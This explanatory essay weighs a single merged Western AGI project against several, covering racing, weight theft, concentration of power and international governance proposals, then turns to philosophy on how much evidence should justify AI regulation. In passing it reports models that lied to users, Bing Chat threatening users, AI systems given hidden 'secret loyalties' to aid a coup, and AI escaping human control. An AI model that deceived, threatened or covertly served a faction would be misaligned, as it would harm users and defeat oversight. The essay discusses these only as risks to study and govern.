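Whether merging the leading AI developers would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point or by 10 depends on how a merger would change people's behaviour. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the main possibilities in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define centralising as merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, and either would need the US government to step in. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American" because they count Google DeepMind as effectively a US company and expect no serious contenders outside the US and China.

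*Should there be just one western AGI project* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter argued that very tight licensing of several companies should count as centralisation too. One of its authors disagreed. The distinction matters because five licensed companies could still watch and undersell one another.

### Racing between Western developers

Companies that compete to build AGI first have a reason to skimp on safety work. They also have a reason not to pause while AI is passing from human level to far beyond it, when a pause would be most useful. A single project has no Western rival to beat.

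Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the difference is as large as it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulators can slow several companies down together. Rivals may also raise standards, since they have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products if customers want and can recognise them.

Some evidence on this exists, though it consists of impressions from a comment thread. One commenter saw no race to the top on safety in the year before the analysis appeared, and later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied and that many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One author shifted their view slightly in response, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better, and said that two projects were probably better than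 one but also better than six. A researcher could get better evidence by comparing how long developers tested models when a rival was about to release one with how long they tested at quieter times.

The commenter also made an argument that does not depend on racing. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous balls, so more projects mean more chances of disaster. The authors replied that one success might rescue everybody, for instance if a company found and shared a reliable way to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend.

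Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 40% chance of building a safe AGI, and that no project's result affects another's.

| Arrangement | What a good outcome requires | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One project | The project succeeds | 40% |
| Five projects | All five succeed | 0.4⁵ = 1% |
| Five projects | At least one succeeds | 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% |

Real projects would use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring both figures for five projects closer to 40%. Which row applies depends on whether a dangerous AI could do more harm than safe AIs could prevent. The commenter thought attack was easier than defence, citing terrorism and assassinations. One author thought a single success would count for more over the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. Records of human attackers are weak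 evidence about that situation.

### Racing with China

A country with a long lead has time to stop and test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the US is 36 months from AGI and China is 48 months away. Pooling the West's computing power brings the American date forward by 6 months, so the lead grows from 12 months to 18. But if China's government responds by merging its own developers, and this brings China's date forward by 9 months, the lead shrinks to 9 months.

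Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons the lead might not grow. A merged project could be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might also be politically hard, even with a comfortable lead.

Another commenter, John Wentworth, thought the analysis had missed the most important point, that centralising would probably slow AI progress massively. Hadshar and Davidson had listed a slowdown as a reason to doubt that a merger would lengthen the lead. One of them understood Wentworth to be counting it as a benefit, because it would leave more time to make AI safe. People can therefore agree that a single project would be slower but disagree about whether that is good.

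The forecast is hard to check. In the thread, some argued that fusion research slowed sharply after one group won most of the funding for a single type of reactor. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, and that the difficulty of the problem had caused the centralisation. It is similarly hard to tell how power-sharing constitutions affect violence, since violence may lead countries to adopt them. Researchers could study how Chinese spending on AI changed after earlier American moves, though that would be only indirect evidence about a merger.

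### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack. It would also have more money for protection than any one of several smaller projects, and easier access to the government's best security.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. That is a reason for governments to help, but they could help several companies rather than a single project. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to be willing and able to do so. They also point out that a merger might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that a very large project could be harder to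 guard. In the comments, one of them gives the example of a 1,000-person project replacing three companies of 100 people each.

Commenters criticised this part of the analysis most strongly. One wrote that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to split the effort, so the chance falls to 33% for each, but the chance of stealing from at least one rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

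This calculation assumes that the projects are equally advanced and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the attempts on all three companies succeeded or failed together, the chance of a theft would be 33%, lower than for the single project. One author also replied that several projects need only be secure enough, and guessed that the government could raise two to five of them to the second-highest of five protection levels, and perhaps to the highest.

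Another commenter objected to comparing an advanced single project with less advanced rivals at the same date. The commenter argued that if both had equally capable models, a thief would have the same incentive to steal from either, and the single project would be better guarded. The effect of reaching that capability sooner was a separate question. The reply was that a merger would convince China that AGI mattered and that the US meant to dominate, so China would try harder to steal the models even at equal capability. This claim is about how Chinese leaders would interpret a merger, so better security engineering would not settle it.

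Better security might also make racing worse. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that protecting the weights gives a state more reason to race, because the outcome matters less if the loser can steal the winner's model. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge this possibility but think a more secure US would probably race less.

Governments could gather some of the missing evidence now by hiring attackers to try to steal weights from each company and from comparable government sites. The results would help show whether one defence or several is more likely to hold, though not how hard China would try to steal the weights.

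### Concentration of power

A single project would control resources that several projects would otherwise divide, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition makes companies sell their best products soon and at low prices, so without it the rest of the world might have access only to much weaker AI. A single project would also probably work more closely with the US government, since the president could give it more attention than each of several projects. A small group might then find it easier to carry out a coup, especially if it could build AI systems with "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve that group's interests.

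Careful design could reduce the danger. The project might train models and test them for safety while private companies adapted and sold them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. The authors think these safeguards would be easier to reverse than competition, because companies must compete to survive, whereas a project follows such rules only as long as someone enforces them. They had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

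Several projects would not guarantee dispersed power either. One might pull far ahead, and chief executives in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the checks that catch secret loyalties. A commenter also pointed out that how power is divided among projects matters only if people keep control of their AI.

Researchers can study how monopolies have treated customers and how well legal limits have restrained armies and intelligence agencies. But none of those organizations could replace most of the people they relied on, as a project with AGI might.

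### Their verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They expect it to reduce racing between Western companies, though not by much compared with good regulation, and probably to intensify the race with China. They therefore doubt it would do much to prevent AI from escaping human control.

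They list several ways they could be wrong. Good regulation of several companies may be unrealistic, or China may lack the computing power to speed up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, and say they have not modelled how the different risks compare. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% would see more risk that a single project could remove, and might reject their conclusion while sharing their values.

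They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, so they favour work that would help in both cases, such as better security or ways to detect secret loyalties. One commenter agreed, arguing that a president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to centralise, but would leave the details to officials who are easier to reach.

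### Six kinds of question

The argument over one project or several contains at least six kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Examples | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effects with evidence now | Do developers shorten safety tests when a rival is about to release a model? How often do hired attackers get into AI companies' systems? | Company records, experiments, comparisons of past releases |
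| Forecasts with little precedent | Would China merge its developers if the US did? Would a project's leaders obey legal limits once they had AGI? | Historical analogies and expert forecasts, with wide ranges |
| Feasibility | Could a president stop other companies training large models without a new law? Would Congress accept a treaty that let allies block a model's release? | Legal analysis, and study of what each party wants and can threaten |
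| Comparisons under a stated criterion | Which arrangement spreads ownership of AGI most evenly? Which leaves the fewest people able to copy the weights? | Data and calculation, once somebody has chosen the criterion |
| The weights given to different harms | How much worse is losing control of AI than a lasting dictatorship? How much extra risk is worth taking for earlier cures? | Moral argument |
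| Who has the right to decide | May Americans alone approve a project that could endanger everyone? Should countries vote by population, by investment or equally? | Argument about political authority |

In Li's notation, causal effects and forecasts concern *f*, feasibility determines which designs belong in *D*, comparisons under a criterion concern *g*, and the weights belong to *v*. Li's functions do not specify who should choose *v*. Someone may be quite sure that losing control of AI is the greater harm and still doubt that they are entitled to impose this judgement on everybody else. Dahl raised this concern about rule by experts.

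Feasibility questions are empirical, but their answers can change as people argue about them. A treaty may be unrealistic partly because people call it unrealistic. On the legal question in the table, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, appears to allow such measures if read literally, but that their feasibility is contested.

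A single sentence can contain several of these questions. Hadshar and Davidson say that several Western projects could have "good enough" security. Checking this requires knowing how skilled the attackers will be, whether the government would pay for protection, and how great a risk of theft is acceptable.

### A break-even calculation

Facts and weights can be kept apart in a calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that moving from several projects to one would cut the chance of losing control of AI by *a* percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by *b* points. Let *w*₁ be how bad losing control would be and *w*₂ how bad the dictatorship would be. If nothing else differs, centralising changes the expected harm by

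*w*₂*b* − *w*₁*a*

Centralising is better when this is below zero. If *a* is positive, that happens when

*w*₁/*w*₂ > *b*/*a*

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the break-even ratio is 3/2 = 1.5. Someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as the dictatorship should prefer one project, while someone who thinks they would be equally bad should prefer several.

An analyst can publish the estimates of *a* and *b*, the reasoning behind them, and the ratio of 1.5, and then advise, "If you think losing control of AI is more than one and a half times as bad as a lasting dictatorship, and you accept that only these two harms differ between the options, a single project is the better choice." This leaves the judgement about *w*₁/*w*₂ to the reader, whereas an analyst who publishes only "centralise" or "don't centralise" makes that judgement without saying so.

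Estimates of *a* and *b* would be very rough, so the analyst should also show how the ratio moves:

| | *b* = 1.5 | *b* = 3 | *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| *a* = 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A reader whose ratio is 10 prefers one project in all nine cells of this table, so they can ignore the uncertainty. A reader who thinks the two harms are equally bad prefers one project in only three cells, and would gain a lot from better forecasts.

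If the analyst must give a single figure, they should divide the average of *b* by the average of *a*. For example, if *b* is 3 and *a* is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the break-even ratio is 3/2.5 = 1.2. Averaging the separate ratios of 3 and 0.75 would give 1.875, which is wrong for someone who wants to minimise expected harm.

If *a* is −1, perhaps because China speeds up, a single project also makes losing control more likely. With *b* still at 3, centralising increases both harms, so no positive weights favour it. The choice then depends only on the facts, at least for people who agree that both outcomes are bad and that nothing else is at stake. Hadshar and Davidson's forecasts come close to this case. If a single project lowers the chance of losing control by only 0.1 points while *b* is 3, the break-even ratio is 30, so centralising is better only if losing control is more than 30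 times as bad as the other harm.

Adding harms is simple. If one project would also cut the chance of terrorists getting hold of a dangerous model by 1 percentage point, and that harm were as bad as losing control, the break-even ratio would fall from 1.5 to 3/(2 + 1) = 1. The weights are harder to set. One author noted in the comments that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, so *w*₂ has to average over very different regimes. Someone who believes that no organisation may take such power, whatever the results, will reject the whole calculation, because it treats power only as a source of possible harm.

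### Three proposals

Later proposals address not only the number of projects but also their owners, members and votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Its nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban large training runs outside the project. The US would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them, and the rest would go to countries that join or keep to the rules. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US could therefore win ordinary votes alone and block any major decision, but it would need allies to pass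 one.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives part of the motivation. If AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it effectively governs the world. The note identifies features that this possibility makes more desirable, but states that it does not show them to be desirable all things considered. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses a similar form of argument, listing considerations that deserve extra weight if machines may come to surpass people.

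The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to keep AGI development in companies. Under open global investment, people and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies, and the host government would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly matches this model, and he takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

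| Proposal | Steps argued as effects | Steps that rest on values |
|---|---|---|
| International project | A monopoly gives time to pause; members who fear each other will insist on checks against dictatorship | Time to pause is worth the loss of competition; a few rich countries may decide for others |
| World government note | A private AGI project could make its chief executive a dictator; countries shut out may resort to sabotage | People outside the coalition have a weaker claim to a vote than to a share of the benefits |
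| Open global investment | Investors will defend the company against seizure; rivals who own shares will race a little less | Buying a share is a fair way to gain influence |

All three arguments rely heavily on feasibility. The international proposal ranks it above every other aim. It describes its own membership as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends the arrangement as possibly the only way to stop one country from deciding alone. Other countries might get better terms by threatening to withhold equipment that the US needs to make chips. If such threats would work, those countries have reason to ask for more than 48% of the votes.

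Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter copy of the proposal, says in a footnote that the author has become more hesitant about the project. The author now thinks it more likely that rapid AI self-improvement will have muted effects and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both are changes in forecasts, so the case for the project could have weakened without any change in the author's values.

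The world government note argues against giving every country a say on numerical grounds. By its count, going from one ruler to 100 million people represented gains eight orders of magnitude, while going on to the world's 8 billion adds only about one more. (The second step is a factor of 80, so nearly two.) This compares ratios. In absolute numbers, the first step adds 100 million people and the second adds 7.9 billion. Ratios may be the better measure of the diversity of moral views, which is the note's concern. But someone the coalition leaves out could still object to being ruled without a vote, however diverse the views it represents.

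It also reports a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. This evidence about attitudes supports a forecast that a global project would be more likely to turn authoritarian, but governments do not always behave as their citizens' survey answers suggest.

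Bostrom compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares. If the US nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of humanity would own all of it and the coefficient would be 0.96. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal.

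The result depends on the criterion. A voter who cares about equality among Americans would prefer nationalisation, which gives Americans a Gini coefficient of 0 for profits. Votes can also be distributed differently from profits. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company in such shares and everybody else held ordinary shares with one vote, the founders would control about 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives these figures only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but the Gini coefficient for profits would not measure how concentrated the votes are.

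Bostrom and the world government note both favour institutions with a track record, but the records are in different tasks. Bostrom trusts property and company law because it is well established, whereas the note argues for democratic government because companies have never had to govern political power. If AGI develops gradually, its owners may remain something like the shareholders of a large company, and the record of property and company law is the relevant one. If a project comes to rule the world, the record of democratic government is more relevant, although no democracy has governed anything with that much power.

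### Whose lives count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, considering only the interests of people alive today. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that such AI could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

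(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

By Bostrom's calculation, launching is better than never launching for any risk below about 97%. If the AI would extend remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%. When he adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, because people die while they wait.

Counting future generations can reverse the answer. As an invented example, if waiting 50 years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, then on Bostrom's life expectancies, launching now gives each living person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Waiting gives them an average of about 390 years, because only about 29% live to see the launch. Eight billion people therefore lose about 730 years each by waiting.

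But the delay also raises the chance that later generations will exist from 80% to 90%. If each of their lives would also last 1,400 years, every possible future person gains an expected 140 years. The total gain to future people equals the total loss to the living if there are 8 billion × 730/140, or about 42 billion, possible future people. People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether to wait, because someone who counts future people equally and expects more than 42 billion of them should wait, while someone who counts only the living should launch now.

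Bostrom leaves this wider view for later work, noting that earlier research found very long delays could be best on it, and says that his analysis implies no particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote it as vague support for speed. Bostrom replied that the restricted view was not one to endorse all things considered, but could be one part of a more plausible ethics and was worth examining separately. Examining it separately is a fair use of normative analysis, though the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is easier to quote than its conditions.

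Even among people alive today, the best launch date varies. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom expects the best date for them to be earlier than for the young and comfortable. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to launch sooner.

The timing question also affects how many projects a person should want. Bostrom suggests that a leading developer could use some of its lead for a short pause, until a rival caught up. That suits someone who considers only people alive today and wants a delay of months. Someone who also considers future generations may want a delay of decades, which would be almost impossible with close rivals. Bostrom worries that a single dominant project could postpone the launch indefinitely, but someone who wants to wait 50 years might see that ability as an advantage.

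## How much evidence is enough to act

Bostrom's launch dates depend on the chance that advanced AI would kill everyone, and nobody can measure that chance well. Governments face the same difficulty in smaller decisions. A minister deciding whether to approve a new AI model will probably ask scientists whether it is dangerous and expect a factual answer. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot give that answer without making a value judgement.

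### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments. One was that scientists choose topics they care about, which Weber had already answered, and another was that they have human biases. Rudner's own argument is about the reasoning that leads from evidence to a conclusion:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
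2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We need very good evidence to say that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, and less evidence to say that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they went ahead with it. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

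Statisticians routinely make this kind of choice. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to find one. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed with Rudner's conclusion. According to Douglas in *Values in Science*, Levi thought scientists should apply the same rules of inference to every hypothesis and ignore the consequences of error. That would make scientists consistent, but a hospital and a belt factory would still have to decide whether the common standard was strict enough for them.

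### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict an AI model that has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *F* be the loss from restricting a safe model and *M* the loss from not restricting a dangerous one, each measured against the outcome of the right decision.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | *F* |
| Don't restrict | *M* | 0 |

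On average, restricting costs (1 − *p*)*F* and not restricting costs *pM*. Restricting is better when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the government should act when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

| Cost of missing a real danger | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| *M* = *F* | 50% |
| *M* = 9*F* | 10% |
| *M* = 19*F* | 5% |
| *M* = 99*F* | 1% |
| *M* = 999*F* | 0.1% |

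Two advisers may agree that *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, is 5%. An adviser who thinks missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction should recommend restricting the model, while one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should recommend leaving it alone. More research on the model could lead them to the same recommendation only by moving *p* below 1% or above 50%.

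*M* depends on facts as well as values. Suppose a rule costs *F* whether or not the danger is real, and the harm it guards against would cost 100*F*. If the rule would certainly prevent the harm, *M* is 99*F* and the threshold is 1%. If it would work only one time in ten, *M* is 9*F* and the threshold is 10%, so people who expect a rule to fail can reasonably ask for more evidence of the danger. The timing of the harm matters too. If the same harm were fifty years away, the threshold for a fully effective rule would be about 2% at Stern's discount rate and about 15% at Nordhaus's.

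The formula also assumes that the government wants the lowest average loss. A government that considered only the worst possible outcome of each choice would restrict the model whenever *M* was greater than *F*, even if *p* were one in a billion. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called this approach "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it treats nature as an opponent deliberately choosing the worst case. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when.

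### Just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey's main reply to Rudner was that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to other people.

Richard Jeffrey used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of contamination is 2%, that the physician would reject the batch at anything over 1%, and that the vet would use it up to 10%. A scientist who calls the batch safe misleads the physician, and one who calls it unsafe misleads the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because it can lead people with less at stake to reject a batch they should use. If the scientist reports the 2% chance instead, the physician and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

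The same evidence can justify one response to a danger but not another. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. If *M*, the harm from failing to act on a real danger, is 999 times the harm from a needless filter on the model's answers but only 9 times the harm from a needless ban, the evidence is strong enough for the filter and too weak for the ban. If scientists reported only that the model was or wasn't dangerous, their verdict would support the wrong decision on one of the two.

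Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who says the probability is 2% accepts the hypothesis that it is 2%, and must still decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view needed a theory of probability that nobody had yet worked out, and that it does not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

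A more practical objection concerns how scientists arrive at the number. The philosopher Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a study, completed in 1978, of rats given the industrial pollutant dioxin for two years. Toxicologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and over the next fourteen years three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed. After an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s, Maine weakened its water-quality standards.

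Toxicologists could give the answer under each reading of the slides. As in the dispute over merging AI developers, only people whose threshold lies between the two answers would need to know which is right. But a study may contain many such choices, and ten choices with two defensible options each produce 1,024 results, which nobody will read. Researchers also can't always estimate how much an early choice affected the outcome. Douglas's example is death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows well how unreliable. Policymakers also want scientists to interpret data for them, since they would do it much worse themselves.

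The form of advice that governments request can also force advisers to make value judgements. If a ministry's template offers only "low", "medium" and "high", someone must decide where a 5% probability belongs. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly on these grounds, arguing that advisers have to make such judgements.

### Values that set the standard and values that replace evidence

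Douglas distinguishes two roles for values, to explain how they can legitimately affect how much evidence scientists ask for without letting them believe whatever suits them. Values play an indirect role when scientists weigh the consequences of each kind of error to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. They play a direct role when scientists treat them as reasons in themselves. A direct role is proper when a scientist refuses to run a painful experiment on primates out of concern for them, but not when someone concludes that a drug is safe because they would like it to be.

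In the formula, the seriousness of an error should change *F* and *M* but not *p*. An adviser who breaks this rule with good intentions can mislead a careful decision-maker. Suppose the adviser believes that *p* is 3% but reports 6% because the harm would be terrible. The minister already thinks missing the danger would be 19 times as bad as overreacting, and so acts when *p* is above 5%. The severity of the harm is then counted twice, and the minister restricts a model that an honest estimate would have led them to leave alone.

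Outsiders cannot see whether a value played a direct or an indirect role in a scientist's reasoning, and Douglas reports that some critics therefore doubt that the distinction helps to police scientists. She suggests looking for patterns. Values in an indirect role lose influence as evidence accumulates, so new evidence should eventually change the scientist's mind. A scientist who never changes their mind either cares enormously about one kind of error or is using values in place of evidence, and in both cases others have grounds not to rely on that scientist. The test is slow, and it works poorly for claims about AGI, where decisive evidence may not arrive until after the decision.

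### Betz's defence of careful wording

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid most of these judgements by claiming less. In his 2013 paper *In defence of the value free ideal*, he says that Rudner's critics and supporters often assume advisers must offer either a plain statement, such as "dioxin causes cancer", or a probability. He points out that advisers can also hedge by reporting a range, saying that a result is possible given what they know, or making it conditional on a stated assumption.

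Betz's "frank scientist" might tell a government that nobody can assign probabilities to the effects of two policies. The scientist might add that some effects of the first policy are possible and others cannot be excluded, while some outcomes of the second can be excluded. Elected decision-makers would then choose how cautious to be. Betz's model is the guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells authors to state a probability distribution where they can justify one, to give a range or an order of magnitude where they cannot, and to admit it where they know very little.

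Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, so someone must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". Such claims could also be false in theory, but nobody worries about that when making policy.

Hedging works in that a weak enough claim is always safe to make. But "it is possible that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe" is true whether the probability is 0.001% or 50%, so it would not help a minister whose threshold for acting is 1%. Betz says that such statements can still inform a decision, for example by showing what the worst case is, which is true if the minister reasons from worst cases. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the IPCC still needs to "translate" claims. A minister with no time to read all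 the hedges will ask somebody what they mean overall, and that person will face Rudner's problem again.

Hedging therefore seems most useful where a plain answer would depend on a standard the audience doesn't share. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging on similar grounds. For example, an adviser who thinks 5% is high enough to call a model "dangerous" should say "5%" to a legislature whose members have thresholds from 1% to 50%. The adviser doesn't need to hedge the claim that the model can write computer code.

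### The case for waiting for better evidence

These questions became a practical political issue in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and other calls for evidence to criticise them, but the calls contain a serious argument.

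The most careful version comes from seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, who ask for a high standard of evidence when governments consider "highly committal" policy. Such policies have a large *F* in the formula, since a rule that turns out to be pointless may delay useful products, favour companies that can afford lawyers, and stay in force for years because officials and businesses have adapted to it.

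Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks, capability gains were increasingly coming from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A threshold based on training calculations can miss those gains.

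Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimates. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

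Sceptics can draw another argument from the formula. As *M* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster can demand action on almost no evidence. These demands may conflict. One person might want a single national AGI project to prevent a loss of control, and another might want to forbid it to prevent a dictatorship. If acting can itself cause a disaster, *F* is enormous too, and a tiny *p* is no longer enough to justify acting.

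These arguments are strongest against sweeping and permanent measures. The argument from missing data supports neither side as it stands, because a government that declines to act is also judging that *p* is below its threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harms. A government using that standard could require strong evidence of a danger without waiting for the catastrophe it wants to prevent.

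### Casper and colleagues' reply

Casper and colleagues, who do not object to evidence itself, argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because of how the existing evidence was produced. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also know more about openly offensive answers than about subtle bias, because offensive answers are easier to detect. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which followed nine successful launches.

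Some researchers compare calls for more evidence before acting on AI with earlier industry campaigns. In a 1965 debate about tobacco, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action" without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

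The comparison with industries such as tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it is weak evidence that people who demand more evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger proved real. To learn how often "we need more evidence" is bad advice, someone would also have to count false alarms. Also, by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas the evidence that AI could escape human control consists largely of experiments and theory.

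Their more important argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by making them document their tests. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues grant that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list fifteen goals:

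| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | AI governance institutes |
| Make developers register, document or report | Registration of models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Expose those documents to scrutiny | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for authorities; courts' power to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers |
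| Bring other information to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and partly adopted five. Canada and the UK had each adopted one, a governance institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

The two advisers from earlier, who both think *p* is 5%, could both support a measure of this kind. The cautious one would restrict the model now and expects to lose 0.95 × *F* by doing so needlessly. The other would leave it alone and expects to lose 0.05 × *F*, since for that adviser *M* equals *F*. A test that showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, before any harm occurred, would save each adviser their expected loss. If the test cost less than a twentieth of *F*, both should want it, even though they disagree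 about the restriction.

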